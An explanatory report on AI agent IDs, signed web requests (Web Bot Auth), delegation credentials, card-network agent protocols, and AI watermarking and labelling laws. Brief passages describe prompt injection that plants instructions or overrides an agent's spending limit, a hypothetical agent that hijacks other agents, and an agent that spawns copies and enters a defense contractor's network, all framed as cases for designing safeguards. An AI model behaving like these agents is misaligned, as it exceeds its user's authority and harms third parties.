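# AI Agent IDs and Whether Voluntary Schemes Become Mandatory

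## What an AI agent ID is and what it is for

An AI agent ID is an identifier for an AI agent and the facts linked to it, such as the name of the company that runs the agent or a list of past incidents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as visiting sites or making purchases, with little supervision. By late 2026 consumers were using agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots to research products, find deals and pay. Academics, standards bodies and companies have proposed IDs so that websites and shops can check what they are dealing with. Most of these schemes are voluntary. People disagree about whether they will stay that way, which depends partly on what an ID can do for the parties to a transaction.

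### A disputed ticket

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis of purchases by agents, gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for a connecting flight and sets some conditions. The agent buys a ticket that meets them all, but the layover is only one hour, during which the traveller must clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller disputes the charge as unauthorized, arguing that the request implicitly required a usable ticket.

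If the airline checks its records, it will find a login, a card number and an internet address. If the traveller gave the agent their own password, these records may look the same as if the traveller had booked by hand. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats consumer agents as the harder case because a company can issue credentials to its own agents but has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent.

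An airline may know that software made a booking but not whose software it was. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026) discusses a bot that books a hotel in Naples, Florida, for someone flying to Rome, and lists the companies that can be involved in one chat. One company may develop the bot, another may operate it, several booking platforms may be connected to it, and yet another company may process the payment.

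In this example, the traveller is the user, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The airline is the service, which decides whether to admit the agent. A bank, shop or public office can also be a service. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent and can stop it. Here it might be a travel site, a card company or a start-up unknown to the airline. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines barred agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and a possible breach of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

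### Identification, authentication and authorization

Identification means picking out one party from all the others, usually by a name or number. Authentication means checking that a claim of identity is true. Authorization means deciding what an identified party may do.

In the flight dispute, the traveller admits to having sent the agent but denies having authorized that purchase. Some instructions leave much more room for such a dispute than others. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) contrasts an order for two concert tickets, on a given night and at up to $400 each, with a standing request for the usual groceries every Sunday, which leaves the agent some discretion. An ID can help establish which software placed the order and who runs it, although it can't clarify a loose instruction. Without that information, the airline may not know whom to ask for the instruction.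 The permission itself is covered by a delegation credential, which is a signed statement of what a user has allowed an agent to do and until when.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, found that the technology is most mature for authentication and less so for authorization. Existing standards cover permissions only in simple cases, and not at all when one agent passes a task to another, which then passes it on again. The survey also points out that better credentials will not let a service be sure what a verified agent will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

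Authentication on the internet relies heavily on public-key signatures. The signer's software generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). To sign a message, the software uses the message and the private key to calculate a string of characters, the signature. Anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can then run a check that succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Because the private key never leaves its owner, a service can verify signatures without being able to forge them. The check does not reveal who the owner is, however. For websites, organisations called certificate authorities check who controls a site and issue a signed certificate that ties the site's name to its public key.

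### The design in "IDs for AI Systems"

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed an ID that contains an identifier and a set of attributes. At the time, commercial AI systems could search the web, send emails and write code.

The identifier is a unique string. According to *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), every agent within a given domain must have a value for the identifying attribute a, and no two distinct agents x₁ and x₂ may share one, so a(x₁) ≠ a(x₂). A model's name fails this test because thousands of agents may run on the same model. It is a partial identifier, which narrows the set of possible agents without identifying a specific one.

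Attributes are any other relevant information about the agent. They can cover its behaviour (past incidents), its properties (test results, or the system card in which a developer describes a system), its context (the standing instructions it runs under) and its relations to other agents (which one created it). For a first version, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest including only a system card, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any agents that this one descends from or that descend from it. The operator need not show every attribute to every reader, and might, for instance, show an identity check on the user to government authorities but not to shops.

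The most consequential design choice is what the ID attaches to. Chan and colleagues attach it to an instance, which is roughly one chat session and is defined by a user and a history of interaction. They chose the instance over the model because two sessions on the same model can behave differently if their users give different instructions, an attacker hijacks one, or one malfunctions. They compare an instance to an individual aircraft. All Boeing 747s share certain properties, but each has its own tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance record. The first half of the suggested identifier names the system and is the same for all its instances, and the second half is unique to one instance.

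An ID of this kind need not name any person. A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes the agent ID, which identifies an instance, from certification, which backs claims about that instance, and identity binding, which ties the agent or its actions to a human or a company. An ID can also carry certifications and an identity binding. An airline that received only the identifier would know which session bought the ticket, but not the name of the person or company behind it.

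### API keys, CAPTCHAs and proofs of personhood

Services already have ways of sorting their visitors. One is the API key, a secret string that lets a customer's software use a service. It usually identifies a user or device only to that service, so it cannot link an agent's conduct on a booking site to its conduct at a bank. Even within one service it is weak evidence of identity because, as NIST points out, anyone who gets hold of the key can use it. Otsuka and colleagues nonetheless cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as parties with identities of their own.

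A CAPTCHA is a test meant to tell humans from software. A visitor who fails is probably a program, but the service doesn't learn which program it is or who is running it. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a service could let an agent with a legitimate purpose skip the CAPTCHA if it presented an ID, and could then trace abuse to that ID.

A proof of personhood shows that a unique human controls an account, without revealing who it is. This helps against someone who opens a thousand fake accounts. It does not identify AI systems, and a verified person may be running forty agents, one of which has gone wrong. Watermarks, hidden patterns in AI output that software can detect, show instead that a text or picture came from an AI.

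### When a service can believe an ID

A string of characters that arrives with a web request proves little, since an attacker can copy it. Chan and colleagues (2024) set out four conditions that have to hold before a service can trust an ID:

1. The ID that the service receives is the same as the one its author created.
2. The claimed author really is the author.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that the service is dealing with.
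4. The service trusts the author.

A different attack breaks each of the first three conditions. In tampering, someone alters the ID on its way to the service, for example by deleting an incident from it. In ID spoofing, an attacker invents an ID and attributes it to a reputable operator. In instance spoofing, the attacker attaches a real ID to a different agent.

Most of the defences already exist. Encrypted connections like those web browsers use protect an ID in transit, and a digital signature from the author exposes a made-up one. Instance spoofing is harder to prevent because a stolen ID carries a valid signature. The ID therefore has to be bound to what the agent sends, and the paper points to existing standards that tie signed data to particular content.

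They set aside whether the author deserves trust and whether the facts in an ID are correct. Both omissions matter because a signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is accurate. Their example is OpenAI, which had released new versions of GPT-4 but, as of April 2024, had not updated the system card since the first release. The 2025 paper adds a worse case from website privacy. TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals, often skipped checks it claimed to make, and one study found that sites with its certification were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. If agent certificates were equally unreliable, services would be better off without them.

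### Two uses, and the alternatives

Chan and colleagues tested their idea on hypothetical cases and asked each time whether something simpler would work. In one case, which they credit to Jonathan Zittrain, a user leaves an agent running to recommend films and products across many platforms. The agent malfunctions and, without the user noticing, spams discussion forums, overloads some services with malformed requests and tries to hijack other agents. With IDs, each service could block the agent and report it to the operator, who could investigate and shut it down after seeing several complaints about the same ID.

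A service can already revoke an agent's API key and block its IP address, as the paper acknowledges. But these steps don't keep the agent away from services it has not yet visited, or show an operator that five complaints concern the same agent. The paper also acknowledges that an attentive user with a good interface could switch the agent off, which makes IDs a backup for users who are careless or running many agents. It is unclear how much damage such an agent would do, or whether the operator would respond to reports. The main benefit of IDs here is that they connect reports from different services, which helps only if many services take part and someone reads the reports.

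In the other case, a user wants to deal with someone else's agent but worries that an attacker has planted instructions in the material it has read, a trick known as prompt injection. A trusted third party inspects the agent's interaction history while it runs, finds no planted instructions and adds a certificate to its ID. The paper notes that the third party could instead send the certificate straight to the user, but the user would still need an identifier to know which agent it refers to. This is a better argument for identifiers than the example of the malfunctioning agent. The drawback is that the inspector sees the whole history, including private matters. Running behavioural tests on the agent and linking the results to its ID might avoid this.

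Chan and colleagues cautiously recommended limited experiments, above all where agents make financial transactions or contact real people. A service might cap the number of requests from agents that show no ID, but it should still let them in. Such a cap would hardly matter to an agent checking one train time, but it could prevent an agent competing for concert tickets from getting any. Chan and colleagues also discuss how governments and large companies could press for wider use of IDs.

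### What counts as one agent

An ID scheme needs a rule for when to issue a new ID, because it is not obvious what counts as a single software agent. Suppose an agent proposes a flight, and the user regenerates the answer and gets a different one. If the user continues both conversations, they share a history but no longer affect each other. Chan and colleagues would give each branch its own ID, with a link to the common ancestor, so that a record of the purchase shows which branch made it. A saved session would keep its ID when the user reopens it, because earlier problems may affect what it does next.

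Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on selected examples, can change how the model behaves in every later session. Under the proposal, the half of the identifier that names the system would then change and be linked to the original.

Agents that create other agents are harder to identify. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who lets an agent improve the home internet connection. The agent creates seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models. Three months later the FBI investigates because something in this group used a defense contractor's network, and several of the agents no longer exist. It is unclear whether to attribute the act to one agent, all eighteen, or some larger group. Under the 2024 design, an investigator would not have to decide, because each copy would have an ID linked to its parent and, through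 it, to the session the user started. But operators can only link activity they can see. A user can paste an old conversation into a new session by hand, or combine two operators' agents in a program at home that neither operator can see. Detecting the pasted conversation might require comparing a user's inputs across sessions, which the 2024 proposal suggests considering only where the stakes are high.

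Other ways of counting agents have different problems. The A2A protocol, a standard for communication between agents, identifies an agent by the web address of its description. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) objects to mixing up names with addresses, because old logs then leave it unclear whether two entries concern the same agent. Philosophers debate a similar question about minds, though a business such as an airline doesn't need the answer. Some chat systems pass a conversation from one model to another partway through. David Chalmers's "thread view" counts one individual across the switch, while *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues for counting one per model.

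The airline needs something close to what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from each act to the human behind it. They also want thick identity, which would divide AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that the law could penalise the agent itself. They class the 2024 proposal among those that could deliver only thin identity. That seems right, since an operator can count sessions but has no comparable way to count goals. Thin identity is probably enough for a disputed ticket, provided the agent can prove the link to a service that has not dealt with it before.

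## How an agent proves who runs it and for whom it acts

The most developed method for proving who runs an agent is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for attaching public-key signatures to web requests. It lets an airline tell where an agent's requests come from even if the two have never exchanged a password. Proving what a traveller allowed the agent to buy requires a separate delegation credential.

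Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current design. Meunier works for Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and Major works for Google. On 1 September 2026 a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted their text as its own draft. Adoption gives the draft more standing than a proposal from two engineers, but it is still a work in progress. The September version lapses on 5 March 2027 unless another replaces it. The group has also missed the April 2026 date that its charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, set for submitting finished specifications for approval.

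### Keys, headers and checks

Websites have mostly recognised bots by IP address or by the User-Agent string, a line of text identifying the program. Anyone can copy that string. IP addresses are harder to fake, but an agent on rented cloud servers may share its address with unrelated users, and it loses any reputation it has built up if its address changes.

Under Web Bot Auth, the operator generates a pair of keys and publishes the public one, usually in a file at a fixed location on its own website. Each time the agent sends a request, its software signs selected parts of the request with the private key and adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel with a web request. A request to look at flights might look like this, with the long strings shortened:

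```
GET /flights/berlin-vienna HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796472300;
    keyid="Qm4x..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:t8Zk...==:
```

- `Signature-Agent` gives the web address where the operator publishes its keys. The label `sig1` ties the three headers together, since one request can carry several signatures.
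- `Signature-Input` lists what the agent signed. `@authority` is the name of the site, `@method` is the type of request (GET asks for a page) and `@path` is the page. The operator's address is on the list too, so nobody can swap in a different one.
- `created` and `expires` are times, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. This signature is valid for five minutes from noon UTC on 5 December 2026.
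- `keyid` is a fingerprint calculated from the public key, which shows the service which of the operator's keys to use.
- `tag` marks the signature as one made for Web Bot Auth, because other systems use the same signing technique.
- `Signature` is the signature itself.

Signing the method and the path is optional, although Meunier and Major recommend it. Everything else in the example is required, except that an agent may sign the page's full address instead of the site's name.

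When the request arrives, the airline's server reads the operator's address and downloads the key file, unless it already has a recent copy. It picks the key that matches `keyid`, rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, and checks the signature. The check fails if someone changed the path on the way. Cloudflare or a similar company can do this for the airline. The signature may be valid or invalid, or the result may be inconclusive, for example because the key file was unreachable. Meunier and Major advise services to treat an inconclusive result as neither valid nor invalid.

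The service also has to record which address each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at its own address and the airline saves it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but gives a reputable operator's address. An airline that looks up keys by fingerprint alone will find the saved key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the reputable operator. It never checks that operator's site, where the key isn't listed. The operator can't detect or stop the impersonation. The draft therefore requires services to look up the address and the key as a pair.

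### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at a certain address signed certain parts of a request. Meunier and Major write that it gives no information about "who operates the Agent". It also doesn't show that anyone gave the agent permission to make the request, or that the agent is harmless, since a fraudster with a website can produce valid signatures too.

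The airline therefore learns a web address, and how useful that is depends on what it already knows about the address. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026. If the address is on a domain the airline knows to be Meta's, it can reasonably conclude that the request came from Meta. The airline can only use an unfamiliar address to recognise the same party when it returns.

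This is much coarser than the ID that Chan and colleagues proposed, which would single out one session. An operator may sign for all its users with one key. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* also describes agents that take direction from users but rely on the hosting platform to sign their requests. The airline then sees the platform's address for thousands of unrelated customers, and may have to block all of them to stop one. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that Cloudflare had since added a "Hashed User ID", which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. This feature is for Cloudflare's customers and is not part of the draft standard.

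A request can also carry signatures from two parties. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which signs both the request and the agent's signature. The airline receiving the request can verify that the browser forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

Signatures are also open to replay, in which an attacker copies a signed request, perhaps from a server log, and sends it again. If the agent signed only the name of the site, the attacker can attach the signature to any request to that site, for any page and with any content, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which still leaves an attacker plenty of time. Signing the method and path limits the attacker to requests with the same method and path, but it doesn't protect the body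 of the request, which usually contains the details of an order. To protect those details, the agent must add a fingerprint of the body and sign that too. The draft makes this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages, but that default suits crawlers better than agents that buy things. A service can go further and require a nonce, a value that works only once.

Operators need to replace their keys from time to time, which engineers call key rotation. The operator publishes the new key next to the old one, starts using it, and later deletes the old one. Services still recognise the agent because they identify it by its address, which hasn't changed. Deleting a key is also the only remedy if someone steals it. The operator has no way to warn services, so they go on accepting the stolen key until they refresh their copy of the key file. The sample file in the draft allows services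 to keep a copy for a day.

If services block agents from one domain, the operator can also set up another and start again with a clean record. The draft has no measures to prevent this, because the protocol is meant for honest clients that want services to recognise them. Blocking a domain therefore hurts only an operator with a reputation worth keeping. A service that wants more protection has to be suspicious of unfamiliar domains, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

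### The choice to sign and the dispute over scope

Meunier and Major write that "a client has a choice whether to sign its requests" and that services are also free to choose how they treat "signed and unsigned requests". In their view, a missing signature is not evidence that a visitor is a bot, a human or someone trying to hide, so it does not justify treating the visitor differently.

But the same draft lets a service refuse an unsigned request with error code 403 and ask the sender to try again with a signature. An airline could do this to every visitor it took for a bot, in effect requiring signatures on its site, and still be following the draft. Members of the working group had worried about outcomes like this for more than a year before they adopted the draft.

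The project began with wide support. At a session in Madrid in July 2025, participants voted 120 to 1, with six expressing no opinion, that the IETF was the right place for the work, according to IETF minutes (2025). The BBC's representative said bots made 23% of requests to bbc.com, even though the site asks some bots to stay away. OpenAI's representative wanted sites to be able to identify the company's agents so the sites could let them in. But the vote came with an acknowledgement that the plan was still fuzzy, and one participant wanted the charter to spell out the risks.

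The charter that followed covers search engines, archivers, link checkers, crawlers that collect AI training data, and AI agents that act for users. It excludes authenticating the user behind an agent, tracking bots' reputations, and detecting bots that don't take part. Under the charter, the group must also avoid creating bottlenecks and address the effects on the openness of the web.

In Montréal that November, several participants challenged the premise. Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell wanted the group to define the problem first, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to make time for that, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Rescorla wanted to protect sites from heavy traffic without ending anonymous browsing. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products, checking what prices an anonymous shopper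 would see. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it something else. Gillmor also argued that sites and disguised bots would keep fighting with or without Web Bot Auth, so its main effect would be to give well-resourced companies preferential access. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity was a good proxy for behaviour. Meunier replied that the proposal was also meant to get bots fair access to the internet. One of the chairs, David Schinazi, conceded that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

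Nottingham (2026) tried to sort out this disagreement in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, an April draft that describes what sites might want from authentication, whether each purpose requires knowing the person or company behind a bot, and how controversial each purpose seems. Nottingham, who had presented the case for the project in Madrid on Cloudflare's behalf, took no position on which uses the group should support.

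| What a site wants to do | Must it know who is behind the bot? | How controversial |
|---|---|---|
| Limit bots that overload it | No | Not very |
| Decide which bots get in | Yes for lists of named bots, not necessarily for conditions such as payment | Disputed |
| Show bots different content | In most cases | Probably, if the bot's operator hasn't agreed |
| Audit how bots behave | Not for the audit, but often for what the site does with it | Not very |
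| Separate bots from people in its statistics | No | Not very |
| Admit its own contractors, such as monitoring services | It must authenticate the specific bot | Not very, though possibly outside the charter |

The two contested purposes are those in which a site would treat particular bots differently. On access, Nottingham reports a concern that a standard could lead to "a Web where all bots might need to authenticate". Launching a new bot would then be harder, which could favour established companies in some markets. Some people think the volume of AI traffic justifies giving sites more control, while others worry about users who rely on agents or accessibility tools to read the web. Some also value bots as a check on powerful sites, though Nottingham points out that some bots are powerful too.

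Most of the uncontroversial purposes don't require a name, which helps the case for the rival design. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes that design, which would let a site limit unwanted traffic without tying each request to a particular sender. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave the two designs 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026). Six weeks later the group adopted signed requests. The adopted text addresses some of the objections, especially in its wording on unsigned requests, but a technical standard can't stop a website from turning visitors away.

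### Delegation credentials

None of this would settle the dispute over the traveller's ticket, because the airline would still not know what the traveller had agreed to. To address this, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed a credential in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It should let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that this human has permitted the action.

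They build on two systems already in wide use. OAuth 2.0 lets people give an app limited access to an account without handing over their password, as when a calendar app reads someone's appointments. OpenID Connect adds proof of who logged in. Both work with tokens, which are pieces of data that software presents to a service. South and colleagues' design has three:

- The user's token identifies the user. It comes from an organisation where the user has an account, such as an email provider.
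- The agent's token identifies the agent and can describe its properties, including its limitations.
- The delegation token links the other two. It refers to both of them, states what the agent may do and until when, and carries the user's signature.

An agent's limitations matter in one of their hypothetical cases. A physician's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, and the portal treats it as able to do whatever the physician can. The agent can only read text, so it skips a specialist's video assessment and bases its diagnosis on the rest. It adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the portal had a record that the agent could not process video, it could have requested that a human review the recording.

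With a delegation token, the service can enforce a spending limit whatever the agent does. If the user instead gave the agent a card number and told it to stay within a budget, the limit would hold only as long as the agent obeyed, and an attacker might persuade the agent to ignore it. The limit in a token has to be something software can check, such as "at most 100 euros" rather than "a cheap flight". South and colleagues also outline a method for turning ordinary-language instructions into such rules, but any mistake in the translation would become part of the permission.

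### An 80-euro ticket under a 100-euro limit

Suppose a traveller lets an agent buy one ticket from Berlin to Vienna, from a particular airline, for at most 100 euros and before midnight. The agent finds one for 80 euros and sends the airline a signed request along with the three tokens. An airline that used both Web Bot Auth and South and colleagues' design would check that:

1. the signature on the request matches a key at the operator's address;
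2. the user's token and the agent's token are genuine and come from issuers that the airline accepts;
3. the delegation token carries the user's signature and refers to these two tokens;
4. the delegation token has not expired and the user has not withdrawn it;
5. the purchase is within the permission, which means one ticket on this route at a price p ≤ 100.

The 80-euro ticket passes all five checks. If the agent picks a 130-euro ticket, it will pass the first four, because the agent, the user and the permission are all genuine, but fail the fifth, because the price is over the limit. An airline that verified every signature but didn't compare the price with the limit would sell the ticket, although the traveller would then have good evidence for a refund.

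Even the fifth check can't catch overspending spread across several sellers. If the permission covered any airline, the agent could buy an 80-euro ticket from each of two airlines. Each would accept because 80 euros is within the 100-euro limit, but the traveller would have spent 160 euros. Only someone who sees both purchases can add them up, probably the bank or wallet that pays. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on such a wallet from Cloudflare, which a user funds by bank transfer and lets an agent use, with optional guardrails against spending sprees. South and colleagues suggest that booking services store the card and enforce the limit, which works as long as the agent uses only one service.

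The one-hour layover from Goodwin's example would pass every check too. The traveller never specified a minimum, so the token would not contain one.

Some of these checks also reveal more about the traveller than the airline needs. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can confirm an agent's authority without knowing who granted it, but is more worried about services combining what they learn. Someone's visits to airline websites reveal little, but their instructions to an agent might show that they have a medical condition and are flying to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. South and colleagues would allow the user's token to be based on an email account or on an identifier that works only in one setting, such as a workplace. A person's purchases would be easier to connect through an email address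 than through the narrower identifier.

Delegation is less settled than signing. Web Bot Auth does not cover it, and Flanagan reports that participants at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco were still discussing whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. That month Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to bring proposals to standards bodies, but Rijo noted that Cloudflare had not named the members. A narrower idea is to tie a token to a key held by the agent's software, so that a thief who copied the token could not use it without the key. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with signed requests, although the proposal has no formal standing at the IETF.

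### How Visa and Mastercard use signed requests

The card networks began building on the standard before it was finished. Cloudflare (2025) announced on 14 October 2025 that it was working with Visa on the Trusted Agent Protocol and with Mastercard on Agent Pay. Both are meant to help shops tell approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Both use Web Bot Auth to authenticate the agent, and Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains how the two protocols extend it.

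The biggest change the payment protocols make is to require registration. Under the draft Web Bot Auth standard alone, an operator publishes its own keys at an address of its choice. Under the payment protocols, an agent has to register with Visa or Mastercard, which list its public key in their own directories. An operator that loses its registration can't get around this by moving to a new domain, as it could under the draft standard. But this also lets the network decide who can register, so a small operator's prospects depend on the network's entry rules.

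The protocols also use the tag to separate browsing from buying. An agent looking at products sends `agent-browser-auth` and one making a payment sends `agent-payer-auth`, so a shop can show an agent its prices and still refuse its payments. Lohe and Allen's sample request carries the ordinary `web-bot-auth` tag, which would fail the check they describe. The protocols also require nonces, which are optional in the draft. This makes sense for purchases because a repeated request could mean a second charge.

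A shop can leave the verification to Cloudflare, which runs seven checks. It confirms that the signature headers are present, finds the key, and checks the signature's validity period, the tag, and whether the nonce has been used recently. It then rebuilds the signed text and verifies the signature. None of the seven checks compares the price with a spending limit, so the purchase of the 130-euro ticket would pass them all. The limit would have to come from a delegation credential or from whoever approves the payment. The protocols can also link the agent to a particular consumer and let the agent find out how the shop wants to be paid, for instance with a network token, which replaces the card number.

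Lohe and Allen also planned a setting for shops that block most automated traffic. It would automatically let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass the shop's other bot defences.

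## Watermarks and provenance labels: from voluntary pledges to law

Marks on AI output have a longer history than signed requests and delegation credentials, which are too new to show whether voluntary schemes become law. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, pledged at the White House to develop watermarks or similar techniques for AI-generated sound and images. By December 2026 China, California and the European Union all had laws requiring such marks.

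A watermark is embedded in the output itself, for example in a picture's pixels or a text's choice of words. A provenance label is signed data, attached to a file, that records where the file came from and how it was changed. Both describe content, whereas an agent ID describes the software that acts.

### An email asking for a refund

Suppose the traveller with the one-hour layover tells an agent to email the airline for a refund. The agent writes an 80-word email, attaches a PDF of the itinerary and sends it.

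A watermark in the email's text could show the airline that a certain company's model had probably written it. It would survive a clerk pasting the email into a complaints system, because the words would stay the same. But it would not show that an agent sent the email, since the traveller could have asked a chatbot for a draft and sent it themselves.

A provenance label on the PDF could record which program created the file and when. The airline would learn nothing about the email from it, and text that a clerk copied out of the PDF would not carry the label.

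An agent ID would let the airline identify the operator whose software sent the message, even if the traveller had dictated every word. The airline would need to know the operator if the same request arrived 500 times overnight. If the email included a photo of a smashed suitcase, a watermark or label would be more useful, because the airline would want to know whether the damage was real.

### The green list of 2023

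*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early and influential way to watermark text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after scoring every possible next token. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses the previous token to set a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone who knows how the generator works and has its key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens to check for the watermark.

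The test is a simple piece of statistics. Let γ be the share of the vocabulary on the green list, T the number of tokens in a text and G the number of green ones. Text without a watermark should contain about γT green tokens, and the test measures how far G lies above that in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If each word counts as one token and half the vocabulary is green, a 200-word text should contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If 130 are green, z is 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2, which exceeds the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues discuss. A detector using that threshold would flag this text. It would also wrongly flag about 30 in a million essays that have no watermark.

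The test would probably miss the traveller's email. If the same 65% of its 80 words were green, G would be 52 and z only about 2.7. Stock phrases make detection harder. After "I look forward to hearing from", almost any writer will put "you", whichever list it is on, and a small bonus won't change that choice. Predictable text therefore has to be longer before the test can detect the watermark.

Rewriting weakens the signal too. If someone randomly replaced 80 of the 200 words in the longer text, about 78 of the remaining 120 would still be green, along with about 40 of the new ones. The total would be about 118 green words, and z would fall to about 2.5. The real drop would be larger, because each new word also changes the green list for the word after it.

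### SynthID and C2PA

*BiMark* (2025), a later watermarking paper, treats the green list as a pioneering method and tries to avoid its side effect of skewing the model's choice of words. Google's SynthID, the most widely used watermark, also works differently. For text, it draws several candidates for the next token and runs a knockout tournament in which scores calculated from a secret key decide each match. For images, one neural network alters the pixels in ways people can't see, and a second network detects the changes.

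Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID*. Its public detector also recognises output from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, and Apple is due to follow. But Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists only images, video and audio as accepted files. A year earlier, Google's *SynthID Detector* had listed text as well. The airline could use the public detector to check the suitcase photo, but not the email.

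The main standard for provenance labels is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, image generator or editing program that supports it attaches a record to each file, stating what made the file and what edits followed. The record is digitally signed and includes a fingerprint of the content, which no longer matches if someone alters the picture but not the record. Deleting the record prevents this check and leaves an ordinary picture.

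Labels often disappear by accident. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the label. According to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*, OpenAI warns that edits, uploads and format changes can also strip or break C2PA data. OpenAI therefore also uses SynthID, since a watermark can survive a screenshot, though a label can hold more information. If OpenAI's verification tool finds neither a label nor a watermark, the result is inconclusive because someone may have removed them.

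### China

China was the first of the three to enforce detailed marking rules. Its internet regulator issued them in March 2025 with a mandatory technical standard, and both took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). Companies must add a visible label and a hidden one. Platforms must verify and preserve the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Nobody may maliciously delete, forge or conceal them, or supply tools to do so, according to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content* (2025). The measures contain no fines and leave penalties to existing laws.

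The rules also cover text. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that when someone copies an answer from Qingyan, a chatbot made by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, a disclaimer is copied with it. The disclaimer is easy to delete, but the rules now prohibit deleting it maliciously.

### California

The California AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI services with more than one million monthly users. Since 2 August 2026, these services have had to put hidden disclosures in their output and offer users a visible one, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). They must also provide a free detection tool. The Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not apply to the refund email.

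The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* was originally due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but an amendment, AB 853, postponed that date and added duties for other companies. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for provenance data in the content they distribute, and from 2028 camera makers will have duties too. The platform rule addresses a weakness in the approach, since a label is of little use if the site showing the picture discards it.

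A company that breaks the rules faces a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to the National Law Review. A violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is not much for a company with a million users a month. The licensing rules may have more effect. If a company knows that a business licensing its system has left out the disclosures, the company must revoke that business's licence within 96 hours.

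### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European rules are broader. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to mark their output, including text, so that software can detect it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, gave companies until 2 December 2026 to bring systems already on the market into compliance, and that grace period has now ended. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

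The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) address agents directly. An agent that emails a person must make clear that it is an AI, for instance with a label at the top of the message. A hidden watermark is not enough because the recipient can't see it, but the text of the email also needs a machine-readable mark. The guidelines also expect the agent to disclose the person it acts for, which goes beyond the basic duty to disclose that it is an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

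When the same agent books a flight through the airline's website, its web requests need no mark, because the marking duty covers only content meant for people to perceive. Under the guidelines, marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. An agent ID has nearly the opposite aim. The guidelines mention verifiable credentials as one way for an agent to disclose what it is, but Article 50 doesn't require signed requests or any other particular form of ID.

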